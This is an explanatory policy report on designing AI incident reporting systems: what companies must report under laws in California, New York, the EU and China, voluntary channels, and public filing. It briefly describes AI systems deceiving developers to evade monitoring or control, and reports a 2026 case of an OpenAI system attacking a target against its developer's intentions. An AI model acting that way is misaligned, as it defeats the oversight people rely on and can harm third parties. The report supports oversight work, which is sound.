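# Designing AI incident reporting systems: what must be reported and who may file

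## What an AI incident report is and who can file one today

An AI incident report describes harm, or a near miss, in which an AI system played a part. The filer, the person or organisation that writes the report, sends it to a recipient outside the company that built or ran the system. The recipient can be a regulator, another public agency, a professional body or a private group that keeps a database. Airlines, hospitals and nuclear plants have long used incident reports, but they are new for AI companies. California, the European Union and China now require some AI companies to report, and New York will from 1 January 2027.

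Researchers broadly agree that more reporting would help, but they disagree about what companies should have to report, what should stay voluntary, and whether users, independent researchers and the public should have their own reporting channel.

### Incidents, near misses and hazards

The most widely used definitions come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), adopt them with one change. Their three terms are these:

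- An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm can be to people's health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. Example: a fake image of an explosion at a US government building circulates and the stock market briefly dips.
- A near miss is an event that could have caused such harm but did not, by luck or because someone stopped it. Example: a driverless car runs a stop sign, and the junction happens to be empty.
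- A hazard is an unsafe condition that could lead to harm but has not yet produced an event. Example: a company releases an untested AI system to the public.

The change concerns near misses, which the OECD classes as hazards. Dixon and Frase separate the two because they would require companies to report near misses but generally keep hazard reporting voluntary. One fault can cause both. The car's drive through the empty junction was a near miss, while the software that misreads stop signs was a hazard before the car was driven.

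Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, divide the sequence that can lead to harm into four stages. A hazard is a condition of the system, and it becomes a situation once the outside world is exposed to it. A situation can then become a near miss or a harm event. Wei and Heim call the first two stages "issues" and the last two "incidents", so an incident in their sense need not have hurt anyone. They found no consensus definition of "incident" as of July 2025. From here on, "incident" means an event that did harm, unless the text says that near misses count too.

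### A report differs from a complaint

Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll in which 81% of consumers with a product problem reported it to the retailer or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer and only 10% to a government agency. If AI users behave the same way, most of their reports will go to companies and never reach a government agency.

CSET's earlier paper, *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), excludes such complaints, along with help-desk tickets and internal bug tracking. It covers only reporting to an independent outside body. Dixon and Frase argue that when incident data goes only to the company, outsiders cannot hold it to account and other developers cannot learn from its failures. The commitments that seven leading AI companies made to the White House in 2023 fell short of this standard. The companies agreed to let third parties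 find and report weaknesses in their systems, but the commitments named no outside recipient for the reports. Wei and Heim are less strict and count a good channel between users and the company as one useful kind of reporting system, which some developers still lack.

The case for incident reports is that testing before release can't catch every problem. Wei and Heim draw on normal accident theory, which holds that complex systems will eventually have severe accidents however careful their operators are. Language models can also show unforeseen abilities after release, and people use them in settings the developer never tested. Recorded harms include a $25.6 million fraud, explicit deepfakes, and the accidental deletion of a company's entire code. Reports could help developers prevent a repeat or check whether a safeguard works, and could help insurers price the risk. Wei and Heim call this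 use safety learning. The other main use is accountability, which means holding an organisation responsible through correction or penalty.

### What the existing databases can and cannot show

Private groups already collect reports of AI incidents. The AI Incident Database opened to the public in November 2020. When Dixon and Frase counted in September 2023, it held 2,813 reports about 547 incidents. The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies Repository (AIAAIC), which started in 2019, had more than 1,100 entries by July 2023. The public can submit media reports to both, and editors, many of them volunteers, check and classify the submissions. The OECD runs a monitor that crawls the web for news of incidents, and the AI Vulnerability Database records weaknesses in AI systems.

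Harm that no journalist writes about is therefore likely to go unrecorded. The entries also vary enormously in how much they cover, so a count of them is a poor guide to how often AI does harm. Volunteers submitted thirteen incidents to the AI Incident Database in May and June 2023. One concerned Tessa, a chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association withdrew after it reportedly gave bad eating advice. Another was a federal investigation of Tesla's Autopilot involving more than 736 reported crashes.

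The databases also lack technical detail. Dixon and Frase (2025) found that they usually name the system and its operator, but much less often include the model's properties, training data or evaluation results. Reporters seldom have this information because developers often do not publish it. The two main databases also classify harm differently, which makes it hard to combine their data. Wei and Heim add that the databases lack adequate support from industry and government, noting that most of the AI Incident Database's top contributors come from civil society. Eight of the nine safety-critical industries they studied do not rely solely on independent databases for reporting.

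When the 2024 paper came out, Frase sat on the board of the Responsible AI Collaborative, which oversees the AI Incident Database. The paper discloses this, and its criticism of the database suggests that the tie did not make the authors more lenient.

### Where the evidence comes from

Almost all the arguments in this debate rely on analogies with other sectors. For the 2024 paper, Dixon and Frase surveyed AI incident databases and government initiatives around the world, then looked for lessons in US healthcare, transport and cybersecurity. They chose those sectors because each is high-risk and already has a reporting framework. The 2025 paper compares the information recorded in AI databases, policy documents and reporting systems in the same three sectors, and CSET presents the result as a reporting template.

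Wei and Heim reviewed the research literature and then examined reporting in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They cover only general-purpose AI, such as large language models. They leave out whistleblowing and security incidents, in which outsiders compromise an AI system.

Both teams picked fields where reporting was already established, so their samples are more useful for comparing working systems than for estimating how often new ones fail. Neither team could observe a mature AI reporting system because none existed.

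### Seven decisions

Wei and Heim's main contribution is a list of seven dimensions along which reporting systems vary. Anyone designing a reporting system has to make a decision on each of them.

| Dimension | What the designer decides | Options in Wei and Heim |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | What the reports are for | Safety learning; accountability |
| Actors | Who files and who receives | Users, victims, third parties, companies, industry employees, governments |
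| Type of incident | Which kinds of event belong | Safety; rights; security |
| Level of risk materialisation | How close to harm an event must come | Hazard; situation; near miss; harm event |
| Enforcement | Whether the law compels filing | Mandatory; voluntary |
| Anonymity | Who learns the filer's name | Open; confidential; anonymous |
| Post-reporting actions | What the recipient does next | Information sharing; public disclosure; audit; regulatory action |

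A reporting system's goal limits its other design choices. People will file few voluntary reports about their own mistakes with an agency that can fine them. Wei and Heim found that systems designed both to learn from mistakes and to hold people accountable are rare, and suggest that a government wanting both may need to build two systems.

### The law in December 2026

The two American laws share most of their vocabulary. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. What the developer must report is a "critical safety incident", and New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists four kinds:

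- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or injury;
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or do over $1 billion of property damage, where the model helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evades control;
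- loss of control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the fourth can apply when nobody has yet been harmed. The stop-sign near miss would not qualify. The fake explosion would not qualify either, because New York does not count lost share value as property damage.

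| Law | Who must report | What, and to whom | How fast | In force? | Can the public file? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes, since 1 January 2026 | Yes, through a state portal |
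| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, for the same imminent risks | No; from 1 January 2027 | Yes, from that date |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | Yes, since 2 August 2025 | The article gives the public no channel |
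| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents, to national market surveillance authorities | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2024 text: from 2 August 2026; the Commission later proposed delaying the high-risk rules | Anyone may complain to those authorities about a breach of the Act (Article 85) |
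| China, 2023 generative AI measures | Providers of generative AI services | Illegal content, to the authorities | No fixed number of days | Yes, since August 2023 | Users may complain to the provider or the authorities |

The California and New York deadlines differ in both length and starting point. California's runs from discovery of the incident. Under New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), New York's starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A New York developer therefore cannot delay the deadline by keeping its own inquiry open. According to a law firm's summary, Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the final wording comes from an amendment that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026. The amendment replaced the December 2025 version and brought the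 law closer to California's, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

Members of the public and developers can now file confidentially in California through a portal linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Under the statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, the office "shall" review developers' reports but "may" review the public's, and New York's law makes the same distinction. Someone who received dangerous diet advice from a chatbot could fill in the form, but would struggle to explain why the event was a critical safety incident.

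Critics object that California's law ignores disinformation, discrimination and environmental damage, and does not cover government systems that score people for benefits or fraud (CalMatters, 2025). The law requires every frontier developer to report incidents, whatever its revenue, although the same article describes it as aimed only at companies with $500 million in annual revenue. California also encourages, but does not require, developers to report incidents involving models below the computing threshold. In New York, the civil penalty for failing to report applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

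Neither California nor New York opens individual reports to public-records requests. California must publish anonymised totals each year, with the first due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's annual reports begin in 2028.

The European and Chinese rows give the laws as adopted in 2024 and 2023, and later amendments may have changed them. The least certain date in the table is the start of the EU's high-risk duties, which anyone relying on it should check in the current consolidated text. Wei and Heim note that the EU Act covers safety and rights harms under one definition of "serious incident", which they find somewhat ambiguous. They also note that a provider can file an incomplete first report and add to it later. Article 85 of the adopted Act includes a right to complain. Dixon and Frase wrote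 that only China's rules provided for reports from the public, but they were comparing those rules with the EU's proposal. They also warned that China's focus on illegal content and rule-breaking could leave out system vulnerabilities and adversarial attacks.

Congress could displace the two state laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan drafted a House bill that would pre-empt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft from September that would place a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. Both bills were still drafts when these accounts appeared, and their effect on incident reporting would depend on the final wording. Each state may also accept compliance with a federal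 reporting rule that is at least as strict as its own, though New York would still require the developer to send it a copy of every report when filing it federally.

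## Choosing what companies must report and what stays voluntary

California and New York require frontier developers to report a short list of very severe events. Policy researchers have proposed options ranging from a much broader duty to no duty, partly because they want the reports for different purposes.

### The main proposals

Dixon and Frase proposed the broadest duty in 2024. The law would require companies to report a core set of incidents. Other incidents could be reported through a voluntary channel, and the public would have a separate one. Dixon and Frase expected these extra channels to reveal new kinds of harm that the rules had missed, and thought a voluntary option might also reduce companies' resistance to mandatory reporting. They left open which events and companies the duty should cover. Their 2025 paper added near misses but did not settle the rest of that question.

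*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), a proposal published by the Federation of American Scientists, asked Congress to create a national hub for voluntary AI incident reports. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards and does not regulate companies, would probably host it. The hub would accept hazards as well as incidents, so an AI lab could report that its model had a dangerous capability before anyone misused it. The form would require little information but allow plenty of detail, and filers could reveal their names to hub staff alone. In return, they might get earlier or fuller access to other people's reports. The estimated cost is $10–25 million a year. The upper figure is poorly supported because the proposal doesn't show how it was derived from the $73.9 million budget of a mandatory cybersecurity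 programme, its stated basis.

A third proposal combines a narrow reporting duty with strong government powers. In *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) would require developers to report only threats to national security. Before releasing a frontier system, the developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by test results, that the system poses no such threat. Any later event that weakened a claim in that document would count as an incident, and the developer would have 24 hours to notify a government agency. For example, if a developer had claimed that its system could not meaningfully help a non-expert attack critical infrastructure, and then found someone using it to plan an attack on an electricity substation, that would be an incident whether or not the attack succeeded. The agency could coordinate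 the emergency response, examine the system and order all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

Wei and Heim endorse none of these designs because they think the choice depends on the goal. Mandatory reports suit accountability because they usually go to a body that can act against the company. For safety learning, a mandate alone may bring in too little information, since severe harm is rare and much of what is useful concerns near misses and flaws. On this view, CSET's mandatory core and the voluntary hub would serve different goals, and a government could reasonably build both.

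### Do mandates bring in more reports?

Dixon and Frase support their case for a mandate with figures from hospitals and roads. New York State requires hospitals to report adverse events, and its system logged 11,028 of them between 1998 and 2003. Over a similar period, the Joint Commission, a national accreditation body with a voluntary reporting system, collected 176 incidents from the state. The Joint Commission asks only for "sentinel events", which end in death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm. "Adverse events" is a wider category, so an unknown part of the more than sixtyfold gap comes from the definitions. The Joint Commission and the National Quality Forum, whose list many states use, agreed in January 2026 to align their event lists from 2027 (TechNation, 2026).

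New York's mandate also worked poorly at first. *Using administrative data to improve compliance with mandatory state event reporting* (2002) describes how reporting varied widely between hospitals and regions in the system's first full year, even after accounting for differences in hospitals and their patients. In early 2001 the state ordered every hospital to search two years of records for incidents it had failed to report, and allowed late filing without penalty for a limited time. Hospitals probably reported some of the 11,028 events this way. The legal duty may well have raised the count, but the state needed the records search and the amnesty to make it work.

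The second hospital figure is even weaker. Dixon and Frase write that only 103 providers had registered with a voluntary federal programme, out of 6,129 US hospitals. Their endnote for the 103 leads to a list of patient safety organizations, which collect reports from hospitals. If the 103 are those organizations, each may serve many hospitals, and dividing 103 by 6,129 does not measure participation. The agency in charge warns that its database is not a representative sample and cannot show how often events occur, which is better evidence.

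Between 2016 and 2021, federal regulators investigated 42 road crashes that probably involved driver assistance. After a 2021 order required companies to report crashes, regulators recorded 522. The order almost certainly revealed crashes that regulators would otherwise have missed, but the ratio of 522 to 42 doesn't measure how many, because regulators choose which crashes to investigate, while companies have to report. The 522 also includes crashes involving both vehicles that assist a driver and vehicles that drive themselves. Dixon and Frase give the period for the 522 as July 2021 to May 2023, but the reports they cite are from June 2022, so it probably ended in May 2022. That would make the rise faster than they thought.

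### Do more reports mean less harm?

A rising count of incidents can mean that companies are reporting more honestly or that their products are hurting more people. Dixon and Frase offer one example of reports leading to safer practice. In 2001, New York introduced rules, based on its reporting data, against operating on the wrong patient or the wrong part of the body. Such events fell from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003, but both figures come from after the rules were introduced, and a drop of eight in one year could easily be chance.

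Wei and Heim have better evidence, from laws that make companies report data breaches to state attorneys general. They cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that these laws reduced consumers' identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report them even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

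These numbers deserve more weight than CSET's because they come from consumer complaints, which changes in companies' reporting habits do not directly affect. Complaints are still an imperfect measure of theft. The suggested explanation is that companies take more care to avoid breaches when they must disclose them. That supports using a mandate to hold companies accountable, but it does not show that anyone learned from the reports. How far the result applies to AI is also uncertain, because a developer may not know how to prevent the failure it has to report.

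### Reporting to a body that cannot punish

Most proposals for voluntary reporting use aviation as a model. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates American airlines, but its Aviation Safety Reporting System is run by NASA, which does not regulate them. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can all file reports. NASA removes identifying details, and the FAA cannot use the reports in enforcement, with certain exceptions. According to Wei and Heim, the system has received more than 2 million reports since 1975, some with information that was not available from any other source.

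A pilot who admits a mistake to the agency that enforces the rules risks a penalty, and the NASA arrangement removes most of that risk. Wei and Heim give another reason to keep regulators out. A regulator may prefer not to invite reports that make its own oversight look bad, while a body with no regulatory role has less reason to avoid them. Companies also have an incentive to work with the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes but cannot regulate, because taking part in an investigation gives them access to its findings.

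The American railways' copy of the aviation system largely failed. Only 23 of about 800 railroads took part, and some of those withdrew because they thought it ineffective. This figure can't be compared directly with the aviation figure, which counts reports rather than companies. But NASA ran both systems, so a trusted recipient is evidently not enough to make one succeed. The FAA had also involved the industry early in the design of the aviation system.

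Wei and Heim suspect that voluntary reporting in AI would turn out as it did in rail. AI developers compete fiercely and are reluctant to share details of their models and training data, which investigators often need. Labour unions help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes, but the AI industry has almost no unions. Harm from general-purpose AI also occurs across many industries, so no single professional community would look after the reporting system as aviation's does. If an AI agency built as close a relationship with companies as the FAA has, critics might reasonably suspect that the companies had captured it.

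The proposed hub copies the aviation model. In a later memo for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, Robusto argues that companies would trust NIST because it does not regulate them and already runs an AI safety consortium with nearly 300 members. Companies may still hesitate to report, since Croxton and colleagues suggest that hub staff might pass reports to the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, both of which can take companies to court. They add that the government should try to minimise retribution against organisations that report, but a cautious company lawyer would want a much firmer promise.

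The hub has one advantage over the rail system, which depended on railroads signing up, because an engineer at an AI company could write to the hub without the employer's agreement. Croxton and colleagues would forbid employers to retaliate, and the hub might depend more on that protection than on companies' goodwill.

### Defining what triggers the duty

Vague reporting rules give companies room to avoid them. When US road-safety regulators were unclear about which defect documents carmakers had to hand over, carmakers denied that defects existed and gave confusing answers. One carmaker later recalled vehicles for the same faults the regulators had identified. Wei and Heim, who give this example, also warn that a very low threshold can overwhelm the recipient with useless reports. Policymakers can invite reports of any possible problem, list the reportable events, or set a threshold based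 on outcomes, system behaviour or broken procedures. Wei and Heim do not know which of these would suit AI best.

The argument became more pressing in June 2026, when OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law that would require companies to report "critical safety incidents". Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, objects that the phrase has no settled meaning. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents to critical infrastructure in 2022, and four years later a reportable incident still had no settled definition. Khan expects the same fight over definitions for AI, and thinks its outcome will decide whether the duty captures real events or "collapses into noise or nothing". The lack of a definition also weakens a 2024 CSET argument, in which Dixon and Frase cited the new cyber rules, including that law,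 as a model of clear instructions.

Khan's objection is weaker against the California and New York laws, which define the phrase. But a developer there must still judge whether a model's deception shows a "materially" higher catastrophic risk. The problem also exists outside America. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists inconsistent definitions of AI incidents among its main findings.

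Ortega designed the national security case to avoid this problem. The OECD's wording includes events that "could plausibly" lead to harm, and Ortega doubts that staff on call at an AI company could apply it quickly. If they learned that someone was about to use their system to attack a water treatment plant, they might need a water systems expert to tell them whether the event qualified. With a national security case, the company would have done much of that thinking before releasing the system.

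Ortega acknowledges that a company could reduce its reporting duty by making fewer claims. The suggested remedy is for the agency to review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the system poses no "unacceptable" cyber risk. But staff would then have to decide what is unacceptable, which is not much easier than deciding what is plausible. Ortega also leaves open how strong the evidence against a claim must be.

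None of these definitions solves the problem of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Khan points out that a developer can no longer observe incidents once it has released the weights, so a reporting duty on developers in effect exempts such models. Ortega suggests that whoever hosts the model might report instead, but leaves the question to later research.

### Near misses

Dixon and Frase want companies to be required to report near misses because these differ from incidents only in their outcome. A near miss can reveal a new risk early and show what prevented the harm, so that companies can strengthen it. They expect voluntary reports of hazards to help developers and policymakers build better safeguards.

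Other industries differ in how they treat near misses. Operators of American nuclear plants must report some events that came nowhere near causing harm. Ortega describes an operator that notified the regulator in 2024 because a backup structure for containing radiation had been out of service for eight hours, although nothing suggested a problem with the reactor. In healthcare, the National Academies' *Patient Safety* (2004) found that some federal systems accepted reports of near misses, while others accepted only reports of events that had harmed a patient. Wei and Heim conclude that near-miss systems are usually voluntary, and that researchers agree people who report their own near misses should not be punished.

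Near misses could easily outnumber all other reports in an AI incident reporting system. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. Another estimate is that up to 300 near misses occur for every harmful event. At that rate, a rule that brought in 100 reports of harm a year could also bring in 30,000 reports of near misses. CSET's version would therefore need either a large staff or a narrow definition of a near miss.

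It would also be hard to enforce. An injured person may complain or sue, but often only the company knows about a near miss. There is therefore a strong practical case for not punishing companies over what they report, even where the law requires them to report it. A regulator could promise not to penalise companies for near misses and still penalise them for hiding one.

### First reports, penalties and legal protection

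A company rarely understands a serious failure on the day it discovers it. Wei and Heim suggest that the most severe AI incidents may call for a short first report soon after discovery, with details and findings to follow. The government can then decide whether it has to act while the company investigates. Ortega's 24-hour notice would likewise contain only a brief account of the event, its effects and the company's response. Dixon and Frase describe a similar change in US cybersecurity rules for federal agencies, which moved the analysis of causes to the end of the process so that agencies could report incidents sooner.

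Penalties for failing to report can make a mandate effective. Voluntary systems protect the filer more often than mandatory ones do, which matters because fear of lawsuits is one of the most common reasons people and companies give for not reporting. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if courts could not obtain their reports. Stated intentions are weak evidence of what people will do, but the answer shows that these physicians worried about their reports being used in court.

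Companies that fear their records will end up in court may also deliberately keep fewer of them, which leaves less to report. Wei and Heim therefore want lawmakers to settle in advance whether courts can demand the reports, what liability comes with filing one, and whether competitors can share safety information without breaking antitrust law. A law can keep a report from being used in court and still let victims sue over the harm, if they can prove their case with other evidence. Shielding the company from those lawsuits as well would encourage reporting but weaken its incentive to be careful.

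### Models used only inside the company

Developers often use their most capable models internally for weeks or months before release, when no outside user can notice a failure. Anthropic used a version of its Mythos Preview model internally from 24 February 2026 and announced it on 7 April. Ortega's proposal covers only publicly released models, and the incident-reporting duty in OpenAI's blueprint covers only "deployed" ones, so neither would clearly require incident reports from such a period. Under the blueprint, though, independent assessors would periodically examine highly capable models in internal use. In the 2026 Hugging Face case, according to IAPS, an OpenAI system picked a target and attacked it against OpenAI's intentions. The case has made it harder to assume that internal oversight will catch every problem.

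The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, has drafted a standard to fill this gap. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers send regulators regular risk reports, separate from incident reports. Each would contain a safety case, a structured argument that using the model internally is acceptably safe. It would cover both the danger that a model misbehaves on its own initiative and the danger that an employee misuses or steals one. For each, the developer would examine whether the model or employee has the means, motive and opportunity to do harm.

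A developer would need a safety case for any internal system riskier than those it has released, for example because it is more capable or has fewer safeguards. If something later undermined that case, the developer would have 14 days to send an update. A significant and unforeseen safety or security incident should also prompt a new case. Otherwise the developer would report every three months, in case many small changes had added up to a large one. California and New York already require regular reports on internal use, but Delaney and colleagues note that the laws leave companies wide discretion over what the reports contain.

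The standard also covers some of what a near-miss system would collect. Developers would list any worrying behaviour they had seen in a model, such as an attempt to do something unauthorised. Delaney and colleagues want the threshold to be "deliberately low", which is easier to manage than in a public system because only a handful of companies would file and the entries would arrive together in a periodic report. Details of defences against rogue employees would go to the regulator in a confidential annex, since publishing them would help such employees.

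As in Ortega's scheme, the company writes the document against which others will judge it. Delaney and colleagues try to offset this by asking developers to present the strongest arguments against their own conclusions and to explain any evidence they leave out. But a regulator without access to the model cannot easily tell whether a report is accurate, as *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) also notes. The paper points to one way around this. In 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, an independent evaluation group, access to their most capable internal models so that it could assess the risks itself.

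## Choosing whether researchers, users and the public can file

METR could examine the companies' internal models because the companies gave it access. Most outsiders have no such access, but they see what AI systems do after release, and some are harmed by those systems. The proposals differ on which outsiders should be able to report, what they may report and who should receive the reports.

### Why let the public report?

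Dixon and Frase argue that any legal duty will miss some harm, either because lawmakers left it out or because it appears only once people start using a system. Their list of well-known incidents includes biased systems for predicting reoffending, recognising faces, hiring staff and allocating welfare, none of which would normally count as a critical safety incident in California or New York.

People harmed by biased AI systems are often the least likely to file a report. A rejected job applicant may not know that software made the decision, let alone that it was biased. Dixon and Frase therefore want the groups these systems harm most to help design the public channel, though they do not describe how. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found limited research on how to support voluntary reporting, for example by people with little technical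 knowledge.

The closest existing model in CSET's paper is the website of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, where anyone can report a problem with a vehicle, tyre or child seat. The agency uses the reports to spot defects, open investigations and start recalls. A driver can usually tell that the brakes have failed, but the effects of an AI system may be much harder to recognise.

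Public reports also leave out much of what an investigator needs. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) write that existing databases lack technical details, including activity logs and information about an AI agent's tools. The company holds most of this information. A member of the public can tell the authorities that something went wrong, but usually can't explain why. Dixon and Frase also consider citizen reporting inadequate on its own, because volunteers may not capture every incident.

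### How much do extra channels add?

Wei and Heim argue more generally for considering coverage, the range of people from whom a system collects reports. Adding a group of filers may reveal incidents that nobody else reported, or add detail to those already on file. In an emergency-room study they cite, reports from medical staff were the most useful for finding new incidents, but reports from patients, families and the hospital's risk managers also helped.

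The best numbers are on aircraft that hit birds and other wildlife. Dolbeer (2015) estimated that 91% of strikes on commercial aircraft reached the FAA's reporting systems. Most reports came through one main system, and at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of reports and added information to another 7% that others had also filed. Without the air traffic staff, coverage would have fallen from 91% to about 85% if nobody else had reported the strikes in the first group.

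That is a worthwhile gain from one extra channel. But air traffic staff are trained professionals, so the study is good evidence for asking several professions to report and only indirect evidence for asking the public. Judging by figures from medicine, a public channel might bring in a small share of reports. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that manufacturers of medical devices file 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) reporting system, because the law requires them to.

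A small share can still be valuable if it covers harm that companies cannot see. Sidhu and colleagues argue that when an AI system's effects are spread across many people, the harm may be detected only if those people report it. They also cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. This shows that automated monitoring misses many incidents, but it does not measure what the public would add, because those humans may have been engineers or business customers.

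A portal run only by the government would probably miss most users' complaints. In the European poll described earlier, most consumers with a product problem told the seller, and only 10% told a government agency. People may be more willing to contact the government about a serious injury than about a faulty product, but the gap between complaints to sellers and complaints to agencies is large, so companies would have to forward the serious complaints they receive.

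Forwarding complaints will become harder as more companies build products that combine models from several developers. A user would complain to the company that runs the app, which might not know which model had failed. Wei and Heim therefore suggest that both model developers and the companies that sell services to users set up reporting channels.

### IAPS's early-warning scheme

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024), from IAPS, proposes a scheme for reporting what a model could do, rather than harm it has already done. A "dual-use capability" here is an ability that poses a serious risk to public safety or security, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, but may also have defensive uses. In this report's terms, it is a hazard. The scheme borrows from cybersecurity, where people who find a software flaw often tell the maker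 privately so that it can fix the flaw before they publish.

It would work as follows:

1. A finder discovers the capability. Finders include the developer's own testers, evaluators it contracts, independent security researchers and government evaluators. All except the developer's own testers are outsiders, although contracted evaluators may depend on the developer for access.
2. The finder tells the developer and a coordinator, preferably a government office. The law would require developers to report, while other finders could do so voluntarily.
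3. The coordinator assesses the report and sends it to the defenders best placed to act.
4. The defenders check the finding and prepare countermeasures before the capability becomes widely known. They could be government agencies, AI companies or others, such as firms that make DNA to order.

In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, academic researchers test an AI tool for designing biological molecules before its release and find that it can produce plausible designs for dangerous viruses. They tell the company, which must tell the coordinator. If the law imposes no such duty and the company doesn't report the finding, the researchers can report it to the coordinator themselves. A government laboratory confirms the finding, and DNA companies help develop screening that can catch designs unlike any known virus.

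Researchers need a direct route because otherwise the company alone would decide whether the government finds out. But someone harmed by an AI system would have nothing to report under this scheme unless the harm revealed a dangerous capability, so the scheme could not replace CSET's citizen channel.

In 2024, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule on reporting by companies that develop advanced models or computing clusters, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* asked the bureau to add a voluntary route for individual company staff and third parties to report. It also asked for extra reports between the quarterly ones, in case of a sudden breakthrough, and suggested that the bureau might sort safety-critical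 information and share it with other bodies.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, also responded. Its *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* recommended a confidential channel for workers at the companies covered. The proposed rule stemmed from an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, so both responses now matter mainly as ideas for future systems.

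### Reporting events and reporting flaws

*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, Stanford University, 2025) proposes a system closer to those used for medicines. Core AI developers would have to report "adverse events", while companies that build on the models and ordinary users could report voluntarily. A central office would receive the reports and pass them to the agency responsible for the sector, such as the FDA for medicine or NHTSA for cars. Where a suitable reporting system already exists, the proposal would extend it to AI.

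Gailmard and colleagues would start with a short, clearly defined list of severe events and expand it after regular reviews, because a broad list could overwhelm agencies with minor reports. They also want voluntary reports to cover less severe harm. These aims conflict somewhat, since a short list for companies does little to limit the total number of reports if anyone can report minor harm from the first day. If the short list applied to the public too, most reports of bias would have to wait. Gailmard and colleagues say that bias remains important, but Dixon and Frase want a public channel now in large part because of bias.

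In 2025, Longpre and co-authors proposed third-party flaw disclosure, in which outsiders report weaknesses in an AI system whether or not anyone has been hurt. Wei and Heim cite the proposal as part of a growing interest in reporting flaws and as an early effort to standardise AI reports so that companies can share them.

The difference affects who can file. Suppose a researcher finds that a chatbot will encourage self-harm if a conversation goes on long enough. If nobody has yet had such a conversation outside the test, the researcher has found a flaw but has no adverse event to report. The flaw might also fall short of the public-safety threat that O'Brien and colleagues have in mind, but a flaw-disclosure channel would accept it. Wei and Heim think flaws may need a separate channel because only experts can find some of them, and experts can supply technical evidence that most users cannot.

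### Too many reports, and false ones

The most practical objection to public filing is volume. Wei and Heim warn that product complaints could overwhelm a system meant for safety problems. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that their coordinator would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports. That is $8,000 to $80,000 per report, far more than an agency could spend on each complaint about a chatbot. A public channel would need much cheaper screening, and a shortened citizen form could help.

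O'Brien and colleagues expect five to ten companies to file most of the early reports, but say that independent filers may come to submit many less credible ones. The coordinator could give known experts an electronic signature that marks their reports as high priority. This would speed up routine sorting, but an unknown person with an important finding could wait a long time, so staff would need to read at least a sample of the low-priority reports.

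Barring the public from filing would not eliminate over-reporting, because companies can over-report too. O'Brien and colleagues cite the CyberTipline, which receives reports of child sexual abuse material in the United States, as a warning. AI companies might also report everything if they feared liability for failing to report.

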